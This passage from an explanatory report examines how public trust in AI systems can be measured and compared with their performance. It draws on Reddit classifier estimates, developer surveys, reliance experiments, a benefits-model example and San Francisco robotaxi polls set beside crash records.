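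Pessianzadeh and colleagues report uncorrected shares but also list the classifier's most common mistakes, so a rough correction is possible. The test set contained about 74 posts that expressed neither trust nor distrust. GPT-5.1 labelled 16 of them as trust and 11 as distrust. Leaving out the few posts labelled "both", let t, d and n be the true shares of trust, distrust and neither. Then

0.314 = 0.819t + 0.005d + 0.216n

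0.267 = 0.050t + 0.923d + 0.149n

and the three shares add up to 1. The solution is about 23% trust, 18% distrust and 59% neither. So most posts probably expressed neither attitude. Trust's lead over distrust is about 4.5 points, but the standard error is more than five, because the test set contained so few "neither" posts. Trust and distrust were close, but it is not clear which was more common. It doesn't help that trust led consistently over time, since the same classifier labelled every month.

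The simpler Rogan–Gladen formula would have given a wrong estimate here. The researchers deliberately filled their hand-labelled sample with posts expressing trust or distrust, so only about 8% of the test posts that did not express trust were mislabelled as trust. Using this 8% in the formula leaves trust at about 32%. But the error rate was 22% among "neither" posts, which are much more common on Reddit than in the test set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of this problem when some kinds of content are harder to classify than others.

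If the hand-labelled posts are a random sample, researchers can instead subtract the classifier's average error in that sample from its overall estimate. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes this method but shows that such corrections cannot fix a badly defined label. If labellers are told to count enjoying a chatbot as trust, the corrected estimate will count it as trust too.

### Who posts and why

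Of the Reddit posts labelled either trust or distrust, 54% expressed trust. That is higher than in most representative surveys, such as Morning Consult's in May 2026, in which 37% of Americans said they trusted AI a lot or some. The dates, the questions and the people all differ. Anyone who posts in r/ChatGPT has probably used ChatGPT, whereas NORC's survey included many people who had never used AI in their personal lives. Excluding those people raises the share in NORC's survey who trust information from AI from 50% to 68%.

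People on Reddit look unusually distrustful compared with other users, probably because they post when something goes wrong and have little to report when a chatbot works as usual. If 68% of the people in these subreddits trusted AI, the others would have to post about 1.8 times as often to bring the share of trusting posts down to 54%. That difference is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The near balance on Reddit could result from two large biases in opposite directions.

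Survey researchers can weight their samples to match the population, but Reddit posts come without the data on age, income and education needed to do this. A person who posts every day also counts many times more than one who posts once a year. The 39 subreddits cover image generators, web development and entrepreneurship, but none is about welfare benefits.

A researcher could search a claimants' forum instead, but posts about the model that picked out Ruth's claim would be very rare. If one post in 1,000 expressed distrust of it, even a classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other posts would produce about as many false detections as true ones.

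### Use without trust

Use is the easiest behaviour to count, but it is weak evidence of trust. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% of people surveyed across 47 countries said they used AI with some regularity, while 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone willing to trust AI used it regularly, 20% of people, or three in ten regular users, would be using it without being willing to trust it.

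Pressure at work may be one reason, since half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Employers' records of AI use may also be incomplete, because 57% of employees said they hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own. In addition, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. They could have trusted the output, but they could also have been short of time or thought the task hardly mattered.

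Software developers are an especially clear case because they use AI heavily and can often test what it produces. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year. In 2026, 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) includes 14,304 responses to a question about how much developers trust AI output.

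| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

In 2026, Stack Overflow added up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reported that 87% have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But these answers were new that year. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% in 2024. Someone who distrusts AI's accuracy in general could easily say in 2026 that they trust it when they can check the result.

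Developers who say they trust AI's code but test every line are hardly describing trust, because trust requires vulnerability and testing avoids it. If their answer isn't counted as trust, the share who trust AI falls from 87% to 39%, and most of that 39% limit the tasks they trust it with.

Earlier comparisons have similar problems. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that among people learning to code, use of AI tools rose from 63% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, while trust in their accuracy fell from 49% to 37%. This would suggest that people use tools they don't trust, but the 2025 survey added a neutral answer, which explains an unknown part of the fall in trust. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email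 list, and that the question about use changed in 2026.

The tasks developers use AI for reveal more about their trust than how often they use it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They delegate most where they can easily spot a mistake. A company could learn about trust from its usage records by looking at which tasks people delegate when mistakes would do serious harm, and how much of the output they check.

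### Appeals, complaints and refusals

A developer can usually stop using a bad coding tool, but Ruth cannot take her claim to another benefits office. If she refuses to send in her bank statements, she may lose the money for her rent. Refusing despite that risk would be strong evidence of distrust, or of something else seriously wrong, but a lack of refusals mainly shows that claimants need the money.

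Opt-out rates are more informative about trust when people know they can opt out, find it easy to do, and lose nothing by it. Suppose 2% of claimants opt out of automated selection when the form is hidden on a website, and 20% do when the department sends them a letter with a box to tick. Trust could be the same in both cases. The department could measure how much the procedure affects the opt-out rate by sending the letter to a random half of claimants.

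The number of complaints may fall because a service has improved, because the department has closed its telephone line, or because people have concluded that complaining is pointless. Claimants who don't know that software picked out their claim cannot complain about the software.

Appeals also depend on what people know and can afford, but their results give some evidence about the decisions. In a hypothetical year, 1,000 reviews end in a reduced payment, 100 claimants appeal, and 60 win. The next year, a charity starts helping people with the paperwork, so 200 appeal and 110 win. Appeals have doubled, but the decisions may be no worse and claimants no less trusting. Appealing also requires some trust, since people who expect the tribunal to side with the department may not bother.

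The number of appeals upheld is evidence of how trustworthy the system is, not of how much people trust it. If the tribunal is usually right, at least about 60 of the first 1,000 decisions were wrong, and at least about 110 in the second year. The true numbers could be much higher, because many people with good cases never appeal. But the 60% success rate can't be applied to all 1,000 decisions, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Estimating the total would require re-examining a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

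Separating the appeal results by how the department chose each claim would reveal more about the model. If claimants won more often when the model had selected them than when they were selected at random, its choices might be leading staff to make bad decisions. Comparing disabled claimants with others in the same way could reveal unequal treatment. But if Ruth's review finds no error, she will have no decision to appeal, and neither figure will include the hours she spent collecting bank statements.

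## Trust calibration: comparing trust with how well a system performs

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how trustworthy it is. Researchers have to compare the two to say whether people trust a system too much or too little. Surveys give some evidence of how much people trust a department's decisions, and successful appeals give some evidence of how good those decisions are. Calibration is hard to measure, partly because trust scores and error rates come in different units, and partly because the average level of trust can be appropriate even when people trust the wrong things.

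### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with a system's capability along the bottom and people's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it, people trust the system too much and tend to rely on it when they shouldn't, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. Below it, they trust the system too little and tend to reject useful help, as the operators in the paper mills did.

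Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose benefits officials give a trust score of 68 out of 100 to a model that is right 60% of the time, and 72 to a model that is right 95% of the time. Their trust rises by only four points when accuracy rises by 35, so their resolution is poor. A researcher who studied only one model that was right 69% of the time would miss this, because the officials would give it a score of about 69 and look perfectly calibrated.

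Specificity is how far a person's trust depends on the particular part of a system or the particular situation. An official who trusts the model on rent figures but not on self-employed earnings shows what Lee and See call functional specificity. One who becomes more careful in the week after a software update shows temporal specificity. An annual survey with one question about the model would not detect either kind.

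Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research. At the least, a high average level of trust is not evidence of poor resolution.

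### A causal test of warranted trust

Trust can also match performance by coincidence. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a company with a large budget, which can afford both an accurate model and an attractive interface. If people trust the product because of its interface, those surveyed will report more trust in products with better models. But if the company replaced the model with a worse one and kept the interface, people would trust the product just as much.

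On their definition, trust is therefore warranted only if changing the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. So people can have unwarranted trust in an excellent system. This won't harm them while the system stays excellent, but if the system gets worse, they will keep trusting it, which could harm them.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a simple experiment to test whether trust in a system is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change how well the system works (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted. A comparison group whose system stays the same would also be useful, because trust may drift for other reasons between the two measurements.

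The Department for Work and Pensions could install an improved version of its model in a random half of its offices first and compare staff trust between the two halves. This would test whether trust follows performance without deliberately making the model worse, which would harm claimants. The same comparison among claimants would probably show no difference, because they would not know which version had checked their claims.

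McGrath and colleagues' experiments with good and bad imaginary systems came close to this test, but they varied the descriptions people read rather than a real system's performance. Outside an experiment, a change in performance can affect trust only if people notice it or hear about it.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Most experiments on calibration measure reliance rather than trust, because researchers can check each decision to rely on a system against the right answer. Suppose a model advises benefits officials on whether each of 100 claims contains an error, and is right about 80 of them. Officials in Leeds and officials in Cardiff each follow its advice on 80 claims, but the advice they follow is wrong 4 times in Leeds and 16 times in Cardiff.

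| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80% | 92 |
| Cardiff | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 68 |

Because a claim either contains an error or does not, officials who reject wrong advice reach the right answer. Both offices follow 80% of the advice, which matches the model's accuracy. But officials in Cardiff follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they cannot tell one from the other. They would have made 80 correct decisions instead of 68 if they had followed all of the model's advice.

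*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the term "agreement fraction" for the share of people's decisions that match the system's. It is 80% in both offices, so on its own it doesn't show whether people rely on the right advice.

Even the separate figures for right and wrong advice leave out what the officials would have decided by themselves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and let them decide again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. This gives two ratios:

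relative AI reliance = times people switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ times people were wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times people kept a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ times people were right at first and the advice was wrong

If the officials had initially disagreed with the model about all 100 claims, relative AI reliance would be 95% in Leeds and 80% in Cardiff, and relative self-reliance would be 80% in Leeds and 20% in Cardiff. Suppose instead that officials in both offices had already reached the model's answer, and kept it, in 40 of the 80 cases where it was right. Excluding those cases, relative AI reliance would be 36/40 (90%) in Leeds and 24/40 (60%) in Cardiff. Officials in Cardiff would then be persuaded more often by wrong advice (80%) than by right advice (60%).

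The two ratios should be interpreted together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer with probability q, whether or not it is right, will have a relative AI reliance of q and a relative self-reliance of 1 − q. These add up to 100%, so only a total above 100% suggests that people can tell when to switch.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly. When the AI's advice came without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But people switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), so the high self-reliance seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch.

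Other participants saw the same advice with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9% and their relative self-reliance 69.5%, a total of 108.3%. This suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong, though the improvement in AI reliance was only just statistically significant. Average trust in the AI was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust would not have detected any improvement.

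Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. They conclude that trust ratings do not show this, since people may trust a system just because it agrees with them. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, and 20 used lay people or online crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI. An official who handles real claims and has to answer for mistakes might take more care than a crowd worker, or might not have time to.

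The ratios also apply only to users. Ruth gets no advice from the benefits model and makes no decisions with it, so researchers cannot calculate how appropriately she relies on it. For decision subjects like her, researchers have to compare the system's performance with how much people say they trust it.

### What language models know and what people think they know

Chatbots are an easier case, because their users see the answers and can say how likely each one is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

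The researchers measured calibration by sorting the answers into groups according to people's confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each group:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers, but only 60% of those answers are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points.

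They measured discrimination, which is close to what Lee and See mean by resolution, with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that someone has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A person who is 80% confident in every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of only 0.5.

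With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. The probability the models assigned to their own answers, which users don't normally see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on about 39% of those questions.

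Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Explanations can therefore raise trust without helping people judge when it is warranted.

The university's announcement, UC Irvine (2025), presents the main finding as a general tendency to overestimate the accuracy of language models. The experiments support this less firmly than the finding about discrimination. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to chatbots doing better would have looked overconfident on these questions even if they were well calibrated in daily life.

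The models are also much weaker than those of 2026. If accuracy rises while people's confidence stays the same, their overconfidence will shrink or disappear even if they get no better at recognising wrong answers. A survey might then show well-calibrated trust in a chatbot even though people miss nearly all of its remaining mistakes.

Steyvers and colleagues also produced versions of the explanations that included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases in which this wording matched the model's confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People evidently adjust their trust when the wording reflects the model's confidence, at least within a single session.

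### Trust over repeated use

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last no longer than a single session. A single session cannot show whether people learn from a system's mistakes. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that few researchers have studied how reliance develops.

De Jong describes two exceptions, studies that Patricia Kahr and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024. In both, people made a series of legal decisions with advice from an AI. Their trust depended on how accurate the AI was, what kind of explanation it gave and when it made mistakes. Timing matters for calibration because people can end up with different levels of trust in two systems that have the same error rate.

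Kahr and colleagues then studied professionals in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025). Through the logistics company DB Schenker, they interviewed people, including truck drivers, who had worked with an AI planning system for a long time. According to de Jong, these experts came to trust the system although they knew its imperfections, and their trust depended on its transparency and consistency as well as its performance. Interviews are good for finding such reasons but can't show how common they are.

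Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants in successive waves. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, but at least 15 of the second-wave participants were new, so some of the increase could come from changes in who took part.

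Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, with or without ChatGPT. The share who got the right answer ranged from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their solution was right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Fewer believed they could prove it.

That gap is weak evidence of poor calibration. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem reported whether they believed the solution, while the accuracy figure apparently covers everyone who submitted an answer, so the two percentages may describe different people. With 23 participants, the accuracy figure alone has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot and did no significance tests. Its main result compares easy and hard problems, not change over the six months. It also concerns belief in particular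 answers rather than trust.

Even years of use may not produce good calibration if people see only some of a system's mistakes. Officials review only the claims that the benefits model selects, so they find out when it selects a correct claim but not when it passes over one with an error. An experienced official could therefore know how often the model raises false alarms without knowing how many errors it misses.

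### Trust as less frequent checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as behaviour instead of asking people about it. In their mathematical model, a user who checks an AI system less often counts as trusting it more. Users repeatedly choose whether to adopt a system and whether to check it, which lowers their payoff, while developers choose whether to make it safe. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through each population as people copy others who are doing well.

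Some users always adopt the system and never check, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using the system if it was unsafe the last time. A more trusting version of this strategy checks every round until the system has been safe for, say, three rounds in a row, and then checks with a probability of only one in four. If a check costs ε and there are ten rounds with a safe developer, the average cost per round is

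(3ε + 7 × 0.25ε)/10 = 0.475ε

So trust saves these users slightly more than half the effort of constant checking, and they still have some chance of catching a developer who turns unsafe.

Checking by users can also make safety more profitable for developers, even when the penalty for an unsafe system is too small to do so by itself. In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns 4 each round that someone uses its system, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5. If users check and leave after the first unsafe round, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 only once, which averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds, while the safe developer still earns 3.5 per round.

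In the simulation, the outcome depends largely on how hard it is for users to check the system. When checking is easy, users keep doing it and developers quickly come to behave safely. When it is moderately hard, behavior moves in a cycle in which users stop checking because developers are behaving well, developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. When it is very hard, cautious strategies do badly, and most users either adopt the system without checking it or avoid it altogether.

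Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: users avoid AI while developers make unsafe systems, users widely adopt unsafe systems, or users widely adopt safe ones. They conclude that the last outcome requires penalties larger than the cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to carry out at least occasionally.

The cycles are the model's most awkward prediction for anyone who tracks trust. In a cycle, users check least around the time developers begin to cut corners, so trust is near its peak just as it becomes least deserved. Whether this happens with real systems is unknown, because the model uses invented numbers and no data from actual users.

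The definition would also count officials as trusting the model if they skipped checks only because they had 200 claims to process by Friday. Researchers could partly separate trust from time pressure by recording how long a check takes and how much time officials have. The definition fits Ruth even less well, because she can neither check the software nor stop using it.

### The slope of a population's trust

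None of these methods shows whether a whole population's trust is well calibrated, but Lee and See's graph suggests a way to find out. A researcher would measure average trust in several systems and fit the line

trust in system s = a + b × measured performance of s + error

The slope b is the population's resolution. If performance and trust both run from 0 to 100 and b is 0.8, then a system that performs ten points better gets eight points more trust. If b is close to zero, people trust good and bad systems about equally, so a rise in trust is no evidence that a system has improved.

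A slope near zero doesn't mean that people are foolish. They can respond only to what they know, so

b = change in perceived performance per point of actual performance × change in trust per point of perceived performance

McGrath and colleagues' experiments suggest that trust can respond strongly to performance among people who know about a system, but few people know about an obscure one. If the slope were 0.8 for the 18% of people in the Ada–Turing survey who had heard of AI in benefits decisions and zero for everyone else, the overall slope would be 0.14. A ten-point improvement in performance would then raise average trust by 1.4 points, which most surveys could not distinguish from chance.

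The intercept a is the trust the line predicts for a system with a performance of zero. A high intercept with a low slope means that people would trust even a very bad system a lot, perhaps because they like the operator or are optimistic about AI in general. But few systems in use perform anywhere near zero, so the estimate depends on extending the line far beyond the data. It would be safer to report the trust the line predicts for the worst system in the study.

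Judging whether trust is too high also requires measuring trust and performance on comparable scales. A trust score of 70 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 70%. Researchers could instead ask people to estimate how many of every 100 reviews find a real error, then compare the average estimate with the true number. This would show whether people's beliefs are accurate, but not how willing they are to make themselves vulnerable based on those beliefs.

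Slopes may also differ between groups. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust in automation changed a lot as its capability changed, while other people's trust hardly changed. Suppose the share of reviews that find a real error rises from 60% to 80%, and officials' trust in the model rises from 50 to 66 while claimants' trust rises only from 40 to 42. The slope is then 0.8 for officials and 0.1 for claimants.

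Perhaps claimants never heard about the improvement, or they heard about it but it did not help them. The department may have raised the success rate by catching more errors, while still making just as many people with correct claims collect their bank statements. In that case, claimants would be right not to trust the model more. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure performance separately for each group, based on what that group has at stake. They would also need to check that the trust scale's loadings are the same for both groups, because unequal loadings would distort the comparison of slopes.

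A steep slope doesn't prove that trust is warranted either, because operators with large budgets may have both better systems and better publicity, as in Jacovi and colleagues' example of the interface. Following each system over time removes the effect of anything about it that stays the same, such as a well-liked operator. Researchers would still need to compare it with other systems, since attitudes to AI in general can change in the same year that a system improves.

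The data would have to include a trust question that names the system and keeps the same wording, along with a performance record for the same period, preferably from someone other than the operator. Researchers would also have to know which respondents had heard of the system. And they would need many systems, or many changes in performance. If other influences typically move trust by 10 points and the systems' performance has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the slope with ten systems is about

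10/(5 × √9) = 0.67

With ten systems, even a slope of 1 would then be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Reaching two standard errors would take about 17 systems, and surveying more people about the same ten would help very little. Errors in the performance figures also shrink the estimated slope. If half of the variation in those figures is noise, the estimate will be about half the true slope.

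Almost no such data exist, and there seems to be no published estimate of b for any country's population. ChatGPT and Gemini have regular trust scores, but people use them for so many purposes that no single performance figure would cover them all. For the benefits model, both trust scores and performance figures are missing. Driverless taxis are a rare exception, because researchers can compare public crash records with local polls.

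### Fairness and accountability

Comparing trust with performance requires a number for performance, but some of the most important reasons to trust a system can't be expressed as one. Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting automation into its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. An error rate measures only performance. Ruth might accept that the model is accurate but still distrust it because she thinks its purpose is to discourage people from claiming.

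Fairness has many measures, and they can conflict. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, and 200 claims from one group contain errors, compared with 100 from the other. A perfect model would select exactly those 300 claims. It would make no mistakes about either group, so it would be fair if fairness means equal error rates. But it would select claims from one group twice as often, which violates demographic parity, the standard that each group should have the same chance of selection. Selecting 150 claims from each group would meet that standard, but the model would have to miss at least 50 errors in one group and select at least 50 correct claims in the other.

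Jacovi and colleagues note that no system can satisfy every formal measure of fairness. They propose requiring every statement about trust to name a "contract", the particular thing that someone trusts the system to do. A claimant who trusts the model to make equally few mistakes about each group and one who distrusts it to select each group equally often could both be perfectly calibrated. They disagree about what the model ought to do, which can't be resolved by measuring its performance.

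Calibration still makes sense for each contract separately. Researchers could ask people whether they think the model wrongly selects disabled claimants more often than others, and compare the answers with an audit. They could test parts of accountability the same way, by comparing the share of claimants who believe they would get an explanation if they asked with the share of those asking who get one. If 70% expect an explanation and 20% of requests succeed, people trust the department too much on that point.

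Someone still has to choose which contracts count. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and found that most work focuses on technical attributes. They describe trustworthiness as a "contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". If the department measured only accuracy, it could classify a claimant who distrusts an accurate but discriminatory model as badly calibrated, and perhaps try to teach the claimant to trust the model.

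Combining the measures of performance into a single score would hide the choice of how much weight to give each one. Suppose a model scores 80 for accuracy and 40 for fairness, and claimants' average trust is 65. With equal weights, its trustworthiness is 60 and claimants trust it slightly too much. If accuracy counts three times as much as fairness, its trustworthiness is 70 and they trust it slightly too little.

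## Robotaxis in San Francisco: public support beside crash records

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, avoid some of these problems. In San Francisco, pollsters have asked about them several times, companies must report their crashes to the government, and an outside body has compared those crashes with human drivers'. Residents also know the system they are judging. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run driverless cars in the city since 2022. Unlike Ruth, both passengers and people on the street can watch the system at work.

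### Three polls of San Francisco voters

GrowSF, a political group that endorses candidates in local elections, has asked twice whether people support or oppose "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. According to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), 44% were in favour and 51% against in September 2023. By July 2025, 67% were in favour and 29% against, and strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%.

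The polling firm FM3 conducted both polls by telephone and online, in English and Chinese. If both had used simple random samples, the 23-point rise would be about eight standard errors. With a design effect of 2.5, as in Gallup's survey, the rise would still be about five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

GrowSF, which campaigns for autonomous vehicles, announced the result in GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), on a page with a tool for emailing the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The question seems neutral, and any bias that was the same in both polls would not affect the change between them. Selective publication is a bigger worry. GrowSF's *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) covers more than 20 questions but none about driverless cars, so the 44% may have first appeared two years later, beside the 67%. GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026)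 has none either. GrowSF may not have asked that year, but it could also have left an unfavourable result unpublished.

The San Francisco Chronicle sponsored a poll in 2026 and reported that 42% of voters considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The trade magazine Mass Transit reprinted the Chronicle's article.

| Sponsor | Interviews | Sample | In favour | Against | Mixed or unsure |
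|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrowSF | 16–21 September 2023 | 458 voters | 44% | 51% | 6% |
| GrowSF | 10–20 July 2025 | 802 voters | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| San Francisco Chronicle | 2026 | 1,077 registered voters | 42% | 18% | 41% |

Only the Chronicle reported a middle category for mixed feelings, so the drop from 67% to 42% doesn't mean that support collapsed. Among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both the 2025 and the 2026 poll. Support on GrowSF's question would have stayed at 67% if about 64% of people with mixed feelings had chosen support when pressed.

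All three polls measure acceptance rather than trust, since a voter might support robotaxis for other people's sake but refuse to ride in one. The polls also leave out children and non-citizens, who cross the same streets as voters.

The reasons supporters gave GrowSF in 2025 are closer to trust. Of 539 supporters, 30% said the cars were safer than human driving and 16% said they were safer than ride-shares such as Uber. If nobody gave both reasons, 31% of all voters supported robotaxis because they thought them safer. These voters may not all have been thinking about crashes. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 23% of Los Angeles County residents considered driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for ride-shares with a driver.

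### Crashes per mile

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with human drivers' in four cities. The comparison was difficult, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), because federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash until 2025, while about half of crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

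The researchers took the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash. That left 736 crashes. They read the description of each one and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736, 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver. For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

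*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall. According to the abstract, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars. This counts against the suspicion that Waymo's cars avoid collisions by braking so suddenly that the car behind hits them.

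The overall result is fairly precise. Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which implies a rate of about 4 per million for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in the crash count, Waymo's rate was probably 59% to 75% lower than theirs. The San Francisco figure is much less certain because it covers only some of those crashes. If 25 of the 64 happened there, the 95% confidence interval would run from 4% to 58% fewer crashes.

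The researchers' judgements about which crashes people would report could skew the comparison either way. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco. The comparison may also have been unfair to Waymo, since it counted Waymo crashes that people should have reported but only the human-driver crashes that people did report.

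According to GrowSF, Waymo's own peer-reviewed research covers 56 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists. These figures matter most to bystanders. Waymo's research and the IIHS study probably cover many of the same trips, and IIHS relied on Waymo for its mileage, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. IIHS does provide an outside check on how Waymo's crashes were counted and compared.

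The main drawback for tracking trust is that IIHS published one rate for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether Waymo's cars became safer between September 2023 and July 2025, while support was rising.

### Injuries across the whole city

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* argues that San Francisco's streets have not become safer. The city recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. The article puts the increase in injuries at 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.

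These totals are a poor test of whether Waymo's cars crash less per mile. Waymo drove only about one in 4,400 of the miles in the IIHS comparison. Its share in San Francisco in 2025 was surely higher, but even if Waymo had replaced 2% of the city's human driving, with 81% fewer injury crashes on those miles, the city would have had only about 47 fewer injuries. Two yearly totals of this size typically differ by about 76 by chance. To reduce injuries by twice that, or two standard errors, Waymo would have had to replace around 6.5% of all driving. Waymo was also already operating in the city in 2023, so that year is not a clean starting point.

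The objection has more force against the claim that Waymo makes the city safer overall. Each Waymo mile causes some injuries and prevents others only if it replaces human driving. If Waymo's injury rate is 19% of the human rate and a fraction r of its miles replace human ones, the net effect per Waymo mile is

0.19 − r

in units of the human rate. Injuries fall only if r is above 19%. If San Francisco's 35% reduction in all crashes also applied to injuries, r would have to be above 65%. Both thresholds assume that the other passengers would not have been travelling by car at all, and they leave out any effect of congestion on other drivers.

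Nobody seems to have measured r. Streetsblog NYC reports that Waymo offered no evidence that it was getting people out of their own cars, and Streetsblog SF cites a finding that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. A resident could therefore accept the crash comparison and still reasonably oppose more robotaxis.

### What happened between the polls

In August 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, received a state permit to expand its commercial service. Eight days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet because of recent crashes, according to slides by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2023). GrowSF's first poll began four weeks later.

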